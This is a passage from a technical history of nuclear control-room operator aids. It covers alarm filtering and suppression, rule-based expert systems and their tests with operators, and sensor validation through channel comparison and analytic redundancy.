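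The event also shows why one tree is not enough. The simplified core cooling tree above would have stayed green all night because the water never came close enough to boiling. The trouble was in the steam generators, so only a tree that checked their level, pressure or feedwater flow would have shown it before the coolant was in danger.

At 1:51:18 the relief valve on the pressurizer opened for the third time and did not fully close. As at Three Mile Island, the indicator in front of the operator showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The plant had installed an acoustic monitor after that accident that could detect flow through the valve, but he did not look at it. He saw that the pressurizer level was steady and concluded from his simulator training that the valve was shut. He attributed the rapid fall in reactor pressure to the open pressurizer spray or to cold feedwater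 reaching the steam generators. As a precaution he closed the spray valve and, 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened, began to close the block valve behind it, which stopped the leak. A working SPDS would have shown him the falling pressure, but he would still have had to work out which of the three possible causes was responsible.

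## Alarm filtering and the risk of hiding an alarm

A safety parameter display leaves the alarm panels unchanged. When a plant shuts down suddenly, hundreds of alarms often come on within several minutes, according to EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003). Many of them signal events that are expected after a shutdown. Alarm processing uses a computer to work out which alarms the crew needs to see. It reduces the number of alarms shown by withholding information from the crew, and a rule that is right in most disturbances may be wrong in the current one.

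### Techniques for reducing alarms

Most of the rules and examples below come from *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000), a study for the NRC.

| Technique | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ranking | Rank every alarm and display it accordingly | Red for a failure that needs action, green for status information |
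| Switching by plant state | Ignore an alarm in states where its condition is normal | Low pressure is an alarm at power but not during startup |
| Suppression of consequences | If the cause has raised an alarm, suppress the alarms that follow from it | A pump trip (automatic stop) suppresses low flow |
| Suppression of the lower limit | When a variable passes its second limit, drop the alarm for the first | "High-high" steam generator level replaces "high" |
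| First-out marking | Mark the alarm in a group that came on first | After a reactor shutdown, the panel marks the earliest shutdown signal |
| Time delay | Raise the alarm only if the condition lasts | A half-second dip in pressure raises no alarm |

First-out marking identifies the earliest alarm without removing any others, which helps the crew work out the order of events. The earliest alarm is not always the closest to the cause, because one variable may be nearer to its limit than another or have a faster sensor. A time delay filters out noise but shortens the crew's warning by a few seconds.

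The designer must also decide what happens to an alarm that a rule rejects. O'Hara and colleagues call it filtering if the crew cannot retrieve the alarm, and suppression if the alarm is hidden but the crew can call it up. In prioritization, the alarm stays in view at a lower rank, for instance in a dimmer colour or on a separate screen. Other writers use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell from a description whether the crew could still retrieve a rejected alarm.

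### A rule that hides a broken pipe

Suppose that pump A sends water through a pipe to a steam generator, with a flow meter at the far end. If pump A trips, a standby, pump B, starts automatically. To avoid a redundant alarm, the designer writes this rule:

show "low flow" if the flow is below its limit and pump A has not tripped.

If pump A trips because of an ordinary electrical fault, the flow dips, pump B starts and the flow recovers within about ten seconds. The crew sees that pump A has tripped, so a low-flow alarm would add nothing. If the pipe breaks while pump A keeps running, the alarm appears as it should. But if the break also stops the pump, the filter could hide an alarm the crew needs.

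| Time | What happens in the plant | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pipe breaks upstream of the meter and the measured flow collapses | "Low flow" |
| 15 seconds | Water from the break soaks the motor of pump A, which trips | "Pump A tripped"; "Low flow" disappears |
| 16 seconds | Pump B, in another room, starts and pumps water out of the break | "Pump B running" |
| 60 seconds | The flow at the meter is still low | Nothing new |

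After 16 seconds the display shows a routine pump failure that the standby has covered. The rule treats the low flow as a result of the pump trip, but here the break caused both. Other alarms, such as a falling level in the steam generator, would probably reveal the break eventually, but the crew would have lost time and might have settled on the wrong explanation.

The designer can repair the rule by suppressing the low-flow alarm only if the trip came first, and then only for ten seconds. A new alarm for "pump B running, flow not recovered" would help too. O'Hara and colleagues describe alarms of this kind, which a computer generates when an expected event fails to occur. But somebody has to think of the case beforehand to make either repair. The repaired rule also relies on the trip signal, so a false signal could still hide a real loss of flow for ten seconds.

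The crew's options for dealing with the original rule depend on where the alarm went. If the computer has filtered it out, they cannot recover it. If it is on a list of suppressed alarms, they can, but a crew that believes the pump explains everything has little reason to open the list. If the alarm remains on the screen at a lower rank, they only have to notice it.

### Too many alarms or one too few

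The case for reducing alarms, and the case against going too far, rest on five premises:

1. In a major disturbance, alarms come on faster than a crew can read and interpret them.
2. A crew in that position misses some alarms that it needs, and frequent false alarms teach operators to discount true ones.
3. Many alarms add nothing to what others already show, so removing them makes the rest easier to find.
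4. A rule responds only to the conditions its designer wrote down, and no designer can foresee every disturbance. Some disturbance will meet those conditions even though the missing alarm matters.
5. The disturbances that nobody foresaw are also the ones for which the crew has no practised response, so it depends more heavily on the alarms.

The disagreement is mostly about quantities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crew misses a vital alarm 20 percent of the time without alarm processing and 10 percent of the time with it, as long as the rules have let the alarm through. If the rules remove a vital alarm for good with probability *h*, the chance of missing it becomes

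*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.10.

This is below 0.20 only if *h* is less than about 11 percent. If the crew can retrieve hidden alarms and finds half of those it needs, the first term becomes 0.5*h*, and processing helps as long as *h* is below 25 percent. Retrieval therefore more than doubles the tolerable error rate of the rules, provided that crews look for hidden alarms.

In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, David Strobhar described a test in which students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority improved performance at that rate by about 40 percent without hiding any. Nuclear crews face much higher rates. Engineers at the Savannah River Laboratory told Rouse and colleagues that an accident there might bring 50 to 100 alarms within a few seconds.

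### Oldbury, Wylfa and Savannah River

British power stations were using alarm analysis a decade before Three Mile Island. The computers at Oldbury, and later at Wylfa, used fault trees, which put each alarm below the alarms it can cause. When several alarms in one branch are active, the lowest is the most likely cause, and those above it are probably consequences. The pump rule applies the same logic to only two alarms, and a tree can mislead in the same way if an event outside it causes both the lowest alarm and one above it.

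Honeywell's *Synopsis* of papers from an engineering colloquium mentions two simpler techniques that the British generator National Power also used for repeating alarms. One automatically shelved an alarm on its tenth occurrence in five minutes, and the other showed repeats at the alarm's existing place in the display. Shelving needs no model of the plant, but it can also silence the alarm on a variable that is hovering at its limit because of a real problem.

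The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, whose three reactors made nuclear materials for the US government rather than electricity, kept every alarm on the panel and added a diagnosis. Olson, Gimmy and colleagues (1980), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Alarms*, explain that operators needed help with medium-sized leaks, which could light many alarms, some of them irrelevant. The plant had ranked alarms within each system but not between systems. For a single alarm, the operator looked up the procedure. For a very large pipe break, emergency cooling started automatically or a special alarm signaled the operator to start it.

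The computer checked for patterns of alarms that a cooling-system leak would produce. In one example, if alarms 17, 49 and 103 were all on, it diagnosed a leak in the primary system. If alarm 3 or alarm 114 was also on, it placed the leak in the pump room. With more inputs it could estimate the size of the leak, and the screen showed the operator which procedure to follow and which television cameras to watch. Whenever any alarm changed, the computer rechecked all its patterns and displayed the most important message.

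In its diagnosis, the computer ignored alarms that were too brief or kept switching on and off, but the panel still showed them. A mistaken rejection could therefore spoil the diagnosis but could not hide the alarm from the crew. The drawback was that the filtering did not reduce the flood of alarms on the panel.

Olson and colleagues also made it easy to change how many alarms a diagnosis required. Diagnosing a primary leak took three out of three alarms, but the designer could change this to two out of three in a table without touching the program. Suppose that each alarm has a 5 percent chance of failing to light during a leak, independently of the others. Requiring all three then misses the leak about 14 percent of the time, and requiring two misses it 0.7 percent of the time. But if each alarm also has a 5 percent chance of being lit for some other reason, requiring two instead of three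 raises the chance of a false diagnosis from about one in 8,000 to one in 140. Olson and colleagues considered giving operators "more" and "less" buttons to adjust the requirement during an incident, but said the idea still needed development.

By April 1982 the plant had installed the system at its K reactor, under the name Diagnosis of Multiple Alarms, and was testing it there after a prototype had run for about six months in the laboratory. Rouse and colleagues report that about 40 alarm trees were in operation and that the plant planned to extend the system to its other two reactors by 1983. About 40 percent of the software existed only to audit the rest. Rouse and colleagues give no measurements of whether crews found leaks faster with the system.

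### HALO

HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic), developed at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, reduced the number of alarms the crew saw. Many automatic actions should follow a reactor shutdown, and ordinary panels report each one. HALO suppressed the signals showing that an action was under way and raised an alarm if a required action did not take place. It also used combinations and sequences of signals, with time delays, to suppress the normal consequences of a disturbance. An overview picture without text showed which parts of the plant had active alarms, and operators could call up more detailed pictures and lists.

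With this design, a quiet screen after a shutdown is meant to show that everything has worked, but it could also mean that the computer has stopped or that a rule is wrong. The developers aimed to have HALO unavailable less than 1 percent of the time, but they told Rouse and colleagues that the logic could contain latent errors. HALO was still a laboratory prototype in 1982.

*Practical alarm filtering*, an article in the trade journal *InTech*, reports that one method was installed in a pressurized water reactor and then in a chemical plant, where it cut the number of alarm messages by 90 percent. That figure does not show whether operators diagnosed faults any better.

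### Tests with operators

O'Hara and colleagues reviewed the tests that tried to find out.

| Test | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO, 1982 | Inexperienced students | Filtered and unfiltered alarms on static displays | More accurate diagnosis for some disturbances, but no faster |
| HALO, 1985 | Seven crews of two operators, 12 simulated scenarios | Unfiltered text, filtered text, and filtered text with symbols | No significant difference in diagnosis, checks or actions |
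| Mitsubishi, 1988–89 | Nine crews of three operators | Alarms ranked by colour and an alarm system without ranking | No difference for the initial fault; faster detection of a second fault in three of four scenarios |
| EPRI, 1992 | 15 licensed operators on an alarm simulator | A screen without the normal shutdown alarms and ordinary alarm tiles | Operators missed half as many unusual alarms |

The early success with students did not carry over to operators on a working simulator. In the 1985 test, crews detected 81 percent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 percent of those that came late, when many alarms were already on. The filter removed about half the alarms but made little difference to this drop. The test also changed the display and the filtering together, so their effects cannot be separated.

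The Mitsubishi result is more encouraging, because a second fault is easy to miss while the crew is working on the first. At Davis-Besse, the relief valve stuck open while the crew was trying to restore feedwater. But Mitsubishi's system ranked alarms and kept status information visible, so the result supports ranking alarms more than hiding them. EPRI's test is the best evidence for suppression, although an alarm simulator leaves out most of the work of running a plant. One operator in the test objected that the timing of the normal shutdown alarms helped crews understand what was happening.

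The experiment that O'Hara and colleagues ran at Halden separated the effects that earlier tests had mixed. Six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator from the plant on which the simulator was modelled, completed 16 trials each. The trials covered eight alarm designs, each with a simple and a complex scenario. The designs varied in three ways:

- **Display:** fixed tiles, tiles with a list of messages, or alarms built into the diagrams of the plant.
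- **Processing:** none, removal of nuisance alarms (about 50 percent fewer alarms), or removal of nuisance and redundant alarms (about 75 percent fewer).
- **Availability:** suppressed alarms on request, or the same alarms on a separate low-priority screen.

Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. The designs made few significant differences to plant performance or to the operators' tasks, situation awareness or workload, and the effects that did appear usually depended on the scenario's complexity. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that all the designs were reasonably good and that operators compensated by looking elsewhere for information. That is plausible, but when every crew succeeds, a test cannot show whether an alarm system would have prevented a failure.

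The operators themselves clearly preferred the greatest reduction, and across the 16 scenarios they identified no important information that the rules had removed. This is the closest these studies come to measuring *h* in the earlier calculation, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 16 scenarios had been a random sample of disturbances, finding no wrongly hidden alarm would be compatible with a rate of up to about 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They were not a random sample, and none of the tests, as O'Hara and colleagues describe them, used a disturbance designed to make the rules hide an alarm that the crew needed.

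Operators also preferred to call up suppressed alarms on request rather than have them always visible in a low-priority list. They said the list rarely held anything useful and might distract them, or that they might mistake it for the main list. But they did not want any alarm eliminated, because they used the extra alarms to confirm events and evaluate disturbances.

Their behaviour with message lists casts some doubt on this preference. Operators often stopped scrolling through the lists when workload was high, and they disliked having alarms on pages they could not see. A crew that will not scroll down a page in an emergency may not open a separate list of suppressed alarms either. Even without a suppression rule, a long list can hide an alarm by pushing it off the screen. O'Hara and colleagues cite reports of this problem at Canadian plants, where some control rooms were returning to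 conventional tiles. In their own experiment, operators wanted key alarms on tiles in fixed places and lists for the details and the order of events.

### What the NRC asked for

The NRC used the experiment to revise NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control rooms. The revised guidelines allow permanent removal only of alarms with no operational significance, and they call for the crew to be able to retrieve suppressed alarms. The study gives two reasons for this: designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so a suppressed alarm may turn out to matter, and operators use apparently redundant alarms to check their diagnosis. However, retrieving a suppressed alarm takes effort when the crew is busiest. If the system demotes alarms instead, the crew has to pick out the important ones from a fuller display.

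Alarm flooding has grown worse in some modernised control rooms. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, written at Halden for the US Department of Energy, concerns a digital system that shows 150 to 200 alarm points on one screen during a reactor shutdown, whereas older control rooms spread their alarms over 12 boards. The researchers proposed using machine learning to switch alarms according to plant state. A learned rule could save engineers from writing each condition by hand, but it would still depend on the disturbances in its training data, which might not include a pipe break that also stops the pump.

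## Rule-based expert systems and their tests with operators

An expert system chains rules, so that the conclusion of one becomes a condition of another, and the chain can end in a diagnosis or a recommended action. An alarm filter, by contrast, applies its rules one at a time to decide whether the crew should see an alarm. Stefik and colleagues (1982), in a tutorial on organizing expert systems, called them knowledge-based because their performance depends on the facts and heuristics (rules of thumb) that experts use. In a nuclear plant, the experts were experienced operators and engineers. Taylor Moore, in the EPRI Journal's *Intelligence Captured* (1985), imagined an operator who, in the middle of the night, needs the utility's best authority on shutdowns and loads a floppy disk instead of telephoning.

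### From readings to a diagnosis

A rule-based expert system consists of a list of if-then rules, called the rule base, and a general program, called the inference engine. The inference engine compares the rules with the known facts, applies those whose conditions hold, and adds their conclusions to the facts.

When a steam generator tube ruptures in a pressurized water reactor, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system, because the reactor water inside the tubes is at a much higher pressure than the water around them. Five simplified rules could detect the rupture. Real rules would have numerical limits and more conditions.

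1. If the reactor coolant pressure and the pressurizer level are falling while the coolant temperature is steady, then the reactor system is losing water.
2. If the reactor system is losing water, and the pressure and sump level in the containment building are normal, then the water is escaping outside the containment.
3. If the water is escaping outside the containment, and there is radioactivity in the steam system, then a steam generator tube has ruptured.
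4. If a tube has ruptured, and the level in one steam generator is rising although it receives no more feedwater than it gives off as steam, then the rupture is in that steam generator.
5. If the rupture is in a particular steam generator, then recommend that the crew isolate it.

Suppose a tube breaks in steam generator B and the instruments show all these symptoms. At first only Rule 1 applies, because every other rule needs a conclusion that the engine has not yet reached. Rule 1 adds the fact that the reactor system is losing water, which allows Rule 2 to apply, and so on until Rule 5 puts a recommendation on the screen. This method, called forward chaining, works from the readings to whatever conclusions they support, which suits a program that monitors a plant continuously.

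Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for the facts that would establish it. To test whether a tube has ruptured, the engine finds Rule 3, whose first condition leads back to Rule 2 and then to Rule 1. If the computer receives no signal for radioactivity in the steam system, the program can prompt the operator for it. If the containment sump is filling, Rule 2 fails and the engine drops the hypothesis without requesting data on the steam system. Backward chaining therefore needs less information, but someone must supply the list of conclusions worth testing.

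Unlike a cause-consequence tree, which stores the whole sequence of one disturbance and the delays between its events, a rule stores a single link that several diagnoses can share. Rules 1 and 2 would work equally well for a break in any pipe that carries reactor water out of the containment. However, the five rules contain no timing. Unless the designer added the order of events, they would accept radioactivity that appeared an hour before the pressure fell, which a tree could reject.

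At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, so Rule 1 would not have applied and the engine would have concluded nothing. An engineer could add a sixth rule, without changing the other five, that infers a loss of water from falling pressure and a shrinking margin below boiling, whatever the pressurizer level. The engine would then have concluded that the reactor was losing water. Rule 2 would have failed because the sump in the reactor building was filling, so the engine would not have attributed the loss to a steam generator tube, as the crew did.

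A programmer could write the same rules in FORTRAN, the usual engineering language of the time, but they would be harder to change. EPRI had paid for a FORTRAN program that diagnosed faults in large pumps from 22 sensors, and Northeast Utilities ran it at Millstone Unit 2 in Connecticut from 1978 to 1983. Anyone who changed one of its rules had to check by hand that it still agreed with all the others. Programs in artificial intelligence languages such as LISP also needed checking, although Moore wrote that they could adjust themselves for consistency as engineers added rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the report of a 1988 meeting, told developers to test for conflicts, loops and gaps among their rules, and found no definite solution in the literature for large rule bases.

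A more solid advantage is that the engine can record the rules it applied. A crew that doubts its diagnosis of steam generator B can see which readings led to it and check them on the panels.

### Response trees and the Idaho experiments

William Nelson of EG&G Idaho developed REACTOR, one of the two expert systems that Pollack previewed in 1982. In *REACTOR*, Nelson (1982) compared a reactor crew to a doctor, who has little to do while the patient is well but must diagnose quickly and correctly in an emergency. The program's event-oriented strategy looked for the cause of the accident. Its function-oriented strategy looked at the plant's safety functions, as the status trees of the safety parameter displays did. According to Pollack, when the program could not determine the cause, it worked out what further information it needed and asked the operator for it.

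Nelson used a response tree to represent the knowledge of how to restore a function. A response tree traces the ways a system can still do its job, much as a fault tree traces the ways it can fail. The IAEA report reprints an example for the low-pressure injection system of LOFT, an experimental reactor in Idaho. The system could draw water from four sources, through either of two pumps, to three injection points. It also had two heat exchangers and two cross-connections between its halves. The tree contained 144 success paths, each a set of equipment that could cool the core.

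Some paths used cleaner water than others, and some delivered it to the core more effectively. To use one of the cross-connections, someone had to go from the control room down to the containment basement to position the valves. The developers turned such considerations into ranking rules in discussions with LOFT operators and numbered the paths accordingly. If the main water tank, one pump and one injection point fail, the tree rules out every path that needs any of them and selects the best-ranked path that remains. The computer can then generate a procedure for that path, including the individual components.

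This helps operators decide what to do, which HRA defines as the second half of diagnosis. It could have shown the crew at Three Mile Island how to get water into the core if their normal equipment had failed, but it would not have shown them that the relief valve was open.

EG&G Idaho tested a response tree in 1983 with 28 reactor operators, for a study that the NRC published as *Response tree evaluation - implications for the use of artificial intelligence in process control rooms*. The operators had to align a system to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise in a simulated reactor despite equipment failures. They performed no better with the response tree.

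An experiment with 28 people could easily have missed a useful benefit, so the null result does not prove that the aid was useless. If half of them had the aid and half did not, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit at the usual 5 percent significance level only if the benefit was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. A benefit that large would put the average aided operator ahead of about 86 percent of the unaided ones. The experiment still did not demonstrate any benefit from the aid.

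Nelson and Blackman (1985), in *Response tree evaluation: experimental assessment of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*, describe a second controlled experiment, again with trained reactor operators. They tested an enhanced version called the automated response tree system and compared the quantitative results with those of 1983. The IAEA's extract from their report explains how the trees work but unfortunately omits the experiments, which were the more unusual part of the project because few developers of expert systems for control rooms compared operators with and without the aid.

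### Aids for boiling water reactors

EPRI's first expert system for reactor operators dealt with an *anticipated transient without scram*. A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor by its control rods. In this kind of accident, an ordinary disturbance requires a scram but the automatic system fails to carry it out. The operator must notice the failure among as many as 250 alarms and act in time. David Cain of EPRI built a prototype for boiling water reactors in about three person-months, using a commercial programming tool. It held 85 representations of reactor components and their relations, and about 225 rules. Under one rule, a demand for a scram is present if the reactor pressure reading is above 1,055. The program could then compare the demand with the state of the shutdown equipment.

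EPRI called the demonstration a success, and a videotape of it attracted interest from utilities. But the program ran on simulated shutdowns instead of live plant data, and the EPRI Journal mentions no test with operators. The journal estimated that a full version might need as many as 2,000 rules, almost nine times as many as the prototype had. Cain also said that the problem of validation, or how to be sure the program had reached the correct conclusion, remained unsolved.

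A larger design at Ohio State University divided the operator's work among three expert systems. Hajek, Miller and colleagues (1988), in *A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant Fault Diagnosis*, describe them:

- The **Plant Status and Monitoring System** watches the plant data for abnormal changes and decides which of the other two to start.
- The **Diagnosis and Sensor Validation System** looks for the fault and for sensors whose readings do not fit it.
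- The **Dynamic Procedure Management System** selects a procedure, checks whether each step has worked, and offers a backup when a step fails.

The diagnosis system arranges faults in a hierarchy, from broad classes down to specific failures. If the evidence rules out a broad class, the program skips everything beneath it. Hajek and colleagues give the example of a boiling water reactor whose water level is falling because a valve has opened by mistake and is diverting feedwater. The controller that should increase the flow and the flow sensor in the diversion line have also failed. The program rejects a loss-of-coolant accident, partly because pressure is not rising in the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor. It then works down through the feedwater faults to the open valve, which it gives the highest confidence score, 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. An asterisk beside the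 score marks a doubtful reading.

The program then replaces the failed flow sensor's reading with the value expected with the valve open and runs again. It reaches the same diagnosis, this time without the asterisk. The two results agree partly because the replacement value came from a pattern associated with that diagnosis.

The procedure system gave priority to symptom-based emergency procedures. If the plant met the entry conditions for one of them, the system started it at once. Diagnosis continued in parallel and, if correct, could add a second procedure that dealt with the fault sooner. A late or wrong diagnosis would not delay the measures that kept the core cool, whereas with a disturbance analysis system it could.

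The Ohio State group tested their programs with the simulator of the Perry plant in Ohio. They recorded transients on it, used the recordings to specify the plant behaviour expected in each fault, and then ran the program to refine those expectations. This method can show that the program recognises faults like those it was tuned on, but gives little evidence about others. Hajek and colleagues reported that the diagnosis system had worked on coolant system faults, and that they had tested only an earlier version of the procedure system. They reported no trial with operators.

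EPRI's emergency procedure tracking system was closer to use in a real control room. Uhrig (1989), in *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, reports that EPRI was developing it with General Electric and the Taiwan Power Company, and that it was being tested at Kuosheng, a boiling water reactor plant in Taiwan. Its developers had rewritten the plant's emergency operating procedures as about 250 rules. The inference engine compared the rules with plant data and gave the crew the steps to take. The system needed no operator input and could explain its conclusions.

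Writing the rules from existing procedures avoided much of the work of interviewing experts, which the IAEA report describes as very labour-intensive. It also meant that the crew's training and the program's advice came from the same source. But any mistake in the procedures would pass into the program.

The computer could evaluate all 250 rules in less than a second and displayed its conclusions within seconds of a change in the plant, but Uhrig gives no figures for the crews. A trial would have to show whether crews with the system chose the right step more often, or sooner, than crews with paper procedures. The system ran on the same computer as the plant's safety parameter display, so a failure of that computer would have stopped both.

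### Better diagnosis at Halden

The strongest evidence for a rule-based aid comes from the Halden laboratory in Norway. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute developed DISKET, a rule-based diagnosis system. According to Uhrig, it stores the characteristic changes of important variables during a disturbance as "fingerprints". In 1991 Halden tested DISKET with nuclear plant operators on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System Developed for the Nuclear Industry* reports that operators made better diagnoses with DISKET.

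Operators using DISKET also followed a more direct strategy of diagnosis. This saves time when the fault is in the rule base. When it is not, operators may need to search more widely on their own to find it, and a crew used to the program's answers may search less. An experiment to measure that danger would need scenarios in which the program gives wrong advice.

*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* reports a test of a diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant. The team that built the system was concerned that an aid might leave the operator with little to do except follow its advice, or with too much to do, because it is one more system to understand and check. They compared a group that used their system with a control group in a model of an ordinary control room. The aided group performed better under some conditions.

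DISKET helped operators find out what was wrong, while the response tree was meant to help them choose among ways of injecting water. The positive result with DISKET is therefore compatible with the null result with the response tree, and an analyst estimating human error could not assume that the benefit of one aid applied to the other. Neither result shows what an aid would do for a crew in a real emergency.

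Halden also developed COPMA, which mainly presented procedures on a screen, though Uhrig lists it among Halden's expert systems. In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, Converse (1995) tested the second version with eight teams of two operators and measured their performance and mental workload.

### Many prototypes, few systems in control rooms

Uhrig cites a count by Bernard and Washio of 287 expert systems for the commercial power industry: 145 in the United States, 71 in Japan, 29 in France and 42 elsewhere. Of these, 20.5 percent were for decision support and 15 percent for real-time diagnosis, which suggests that roughly a hundred were of kinds that might serve a control room. But Uhrig calls these potential applications, and writes that most of the systems in operation worked outside the control room or for staff other than reactor operators, and that only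 a few dealt with operators or control room procedures.

Typical working systems planned outages, advised welders or checked compliance with operating limits. CLEO, at the Hanford site in Washington State, reproduced the knowledge of an engineer named Leo who planned the refuelling of a test reactor. It listed the fuel movements in under 30 seconds, where conventional methods took days or weeks. Refuelling suits an expert system because engineers can check the whole plan before anyone moves fuel, whereas a crew that receives a diagnosis during an accident has far less time to check it.

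The few exceptions included the alarm diagnosis system at Savannah River, which by 1989 had been in use for several years and took signals from 235 alarms. REALM, a program for deciding how serious an emergency is, ran in parallel with normal operations at Indian Point 2 in New York and was also used for training. Uhrig writes that it performed well. Its developers, like those of the Kuosheng system, began with written rules, in this case about 20 pages of official guidance on classifying emergencies.

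The counts also depend on what qualifies as an expert system. Uhrig includes the Savannah River program, which matches alarms against logic trees. Gordon Shugars, who managed EPRI's pump project, said that the program at Millstone was not a true expert system because it was written in FORTRAN, although it imitated an experienced machinery analyst. A definition based on programming language would exclude the Millstone program, which ran in a plant for years, but would still count many programs that were never used outside a laboratory.

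The IAEA meeting listed about 40 applications, from France, Canada, Britain, Hungary and several other countries, and warned that it had probably missed others, particularly in the United States and Japan. Rule-based systems on personal computers were the most common. Most countries that had committed to the technology were still building prototypes, and the more sophisticated systems were still under development. The working group rated possible new applications from 0 to 4 on several benefits, counting risk reduction twice. It reached these ratings by consensus, called them subjective, and said they needed to be validated by further work.

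Z. Boger of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission searched the literature for the same meeting and classified 239 references by the type of organisation that produced them. Universities and national research institutes produced 157, vendors, utilities and other companies produced 73, and regulatory and safety organisations produced only nine. Boger concluded that expert systems for nuclear plants were still at the research and development stage, and took the small number from regulators as a sign that verification and validation would be one of the main obstacles to their use.

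## Checking the sensors before trusting the diagnosis

An expert system whose rules are all correct can still give a wrong answer if one of its readings is wrong. For example, the five rules for a ruptured steam generator tube could misdiagnose a broken pipe inside the containment building. Suppose the gauge in the containment sump has stuck at its normal reading, the pressure in the building has not yet risen, and a small, long-standing tube leak has left some radioactivity in the steam system. Rule 1 correctly concludes that the reactor is losing water. Rule 2 should fail, but because the sump looks normal, it places the leak outside the containment, and Rule 3 then diagnoses a ruptured tube. If the crew asks for the reasons, the system lists the rules it used, all of which it applied correctly.

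The more readings a diagnosis depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. With ten readings that each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, that likelihood is almost 10 percent. The patent *Rule based diagnostic system with dynamic alteration capability* notes that bad sensor data can lead to a false diagnosis of a malfunction or hide a real one. According to *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*, a large plant sends signals from several hundred instrument channels to its control, safety and monitoring systems, which is too many for operators to verify themselves.

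Holbert and Upadhyaya (1990), in *An Integrated Signal Validation System for Nuclear Power Plants*, define signal validation as detecting, isolating and characterizing faulty signals. Detection establishes that some signal is wrong, isolation identifies which one, and characterization describes the fault, for instance as drift or excess noise.

### Comparing channels

Plants measure many important variables with several sensors, each on its own channel. Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, call this direct redundancy. Their method, developed at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts, gives each channel an error bound, the largest error it should show while it is working. The manufacturer's tolerances are usually enough to set it. Two channels are consistent if their readings *m* differ by no more than the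 sum of their bounds *b*:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ≤ *b*₁ + *b*₂.

Suppose three channels measure reactor power as 50, 51 and 70 percent. Each has a tolerance of 3 percentage points, so two working channels can differ by at most 6. The first two differ by 1, but the third differs from them by 20 and 19, so the program isolates it and reports the average of the other two, 50.5 percent.

Comparing the channels does not always show which one is wrong. If they read 50, 55 and 60, the middle reading is consistent with both of the others, but those two are inconsistent with each other. Ray and colleagues therefore used the pairwise comparisons to grade each channel on several levels instead of marking it as working or failed.

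A parity-space test expresses the same comparison geometrically. Subtracting the average of the first set of readings, 57, from each reading leaves −7, −6 and +13. These remainders would not change if the reactor's power rose by 10 percent and all three channels followed it, so they reflect only the channels' errors. If a single channel reads too high, the remainders are in the proportions −1, −1 and 2, with the 2 at the faulty channel. The remainders here nearly match that pattern, with the third channel about 20 percent too high.

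In general, the readings form a list *m* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the true value, *H* is a column of ones and *e* contains the errors. The designer chooses a matrix *V* with perpendicular rows of length one such that *VH* = 0. Multiplying the readings by *V* then removes the true value:

*p* = *Vm* = *Ve*.

With three channels, this parity vector *p* has two components and can be drawn as an arrow on a plane. Its length shows how much the channels disagree, and its direction shows which one is at fault. The arrow for readings of 50, 51 and 70 is 15.9 units long and points within 3 degrees of the direction for a third channel that reads too high. The directions for the other two channels are 120 degrees to either side.

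Noise will sometimes push a healthy channel outside its bound. Ray, Desai and Deyst (1983), in *On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor by Sequential Testing*, dealt with this by accumulating evidence over successive readings. In a simplified example, if noise makes a healthy channel look inconsistent once in 1,000 readings and the computer takes one reading a second, an alarm on every inconsistency would sound 86 times a day. Waiting for three inconsistencies in a row would cut that to about one false alarm in 32 years, but would delay a real alarm by two seconds. The real gain is smaller, because successive errors are often related.

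### Calculating a third value

With only two channels, reading 50 and 70 percent, the computer can detect a fault but can't identify which channel has it. The remainders are −10 and +10 whether the first channel reads 20 points too low or the second reads 20 points too high. Ray and colleagues noted that many variables outside the safety systems of commercial plants had fewer than three sensors, including feedwater flow and main steam flow in pressurized water reactors. Adding sensors was often impractical because of cost, lack of space or radiation.

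Analytic redundancy supplies the missing value by calculating it from other measurements and a physical relationship. For example, the heat a reactor gives its coolant equals the coolant flow times the water's heat capacity times its rise in temperature. If the water warms by 60 degrees Fahrenheit at full power and now warms by 31 degrees at the same flow, the power must be about 52 percent. If this calculated value has an error bound of 5 points, a sensor can differ from it by up to 8 points and still agree. The channel at 50 therefore passes the test, and the channel at 70 fails.

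A less precise calculation locates fewer faults. Channels at 50 and 58 are inconsistent, but a calculated value of 54 with the same bound of 5 agrees with both, so it doesn't show which one is faulty. A bad flow reading in the calculation could also lead the computer to reject the wrong power channel, so Ray and colleagues gave their model only measurements that had already passed a comparison.

### What the tests measured

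They tried the method on the 5-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reactor had four measurements of power and four of coolant flow, but only two of the difference between the coolant's hot and cold temperatures. A model calculated a third value for this difference from the validated power and flow, allowing for heat lost to the surroundings and the time the water took to travel around the loop. At full load the two sensors averaged 7.81 and 7.73 degrees Celsius, and the model averaged 7.74. The program took up about 20 kilobytes and needed less than 130 milliseconds per cycle.

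In several months of testing there were "practically no false alarms". One flow sensor failed on its own during that time, abruptly and by a large amount, and the program isolated it immediately. Ray and colleagues also simulated faults while the reactor was running:

- When they miscalibrated a sensor, the program isolated it within a few samples.
- When they made a sensor drift, an alarm came once the drift exceeded the error bound, and sooner for faster drifts.
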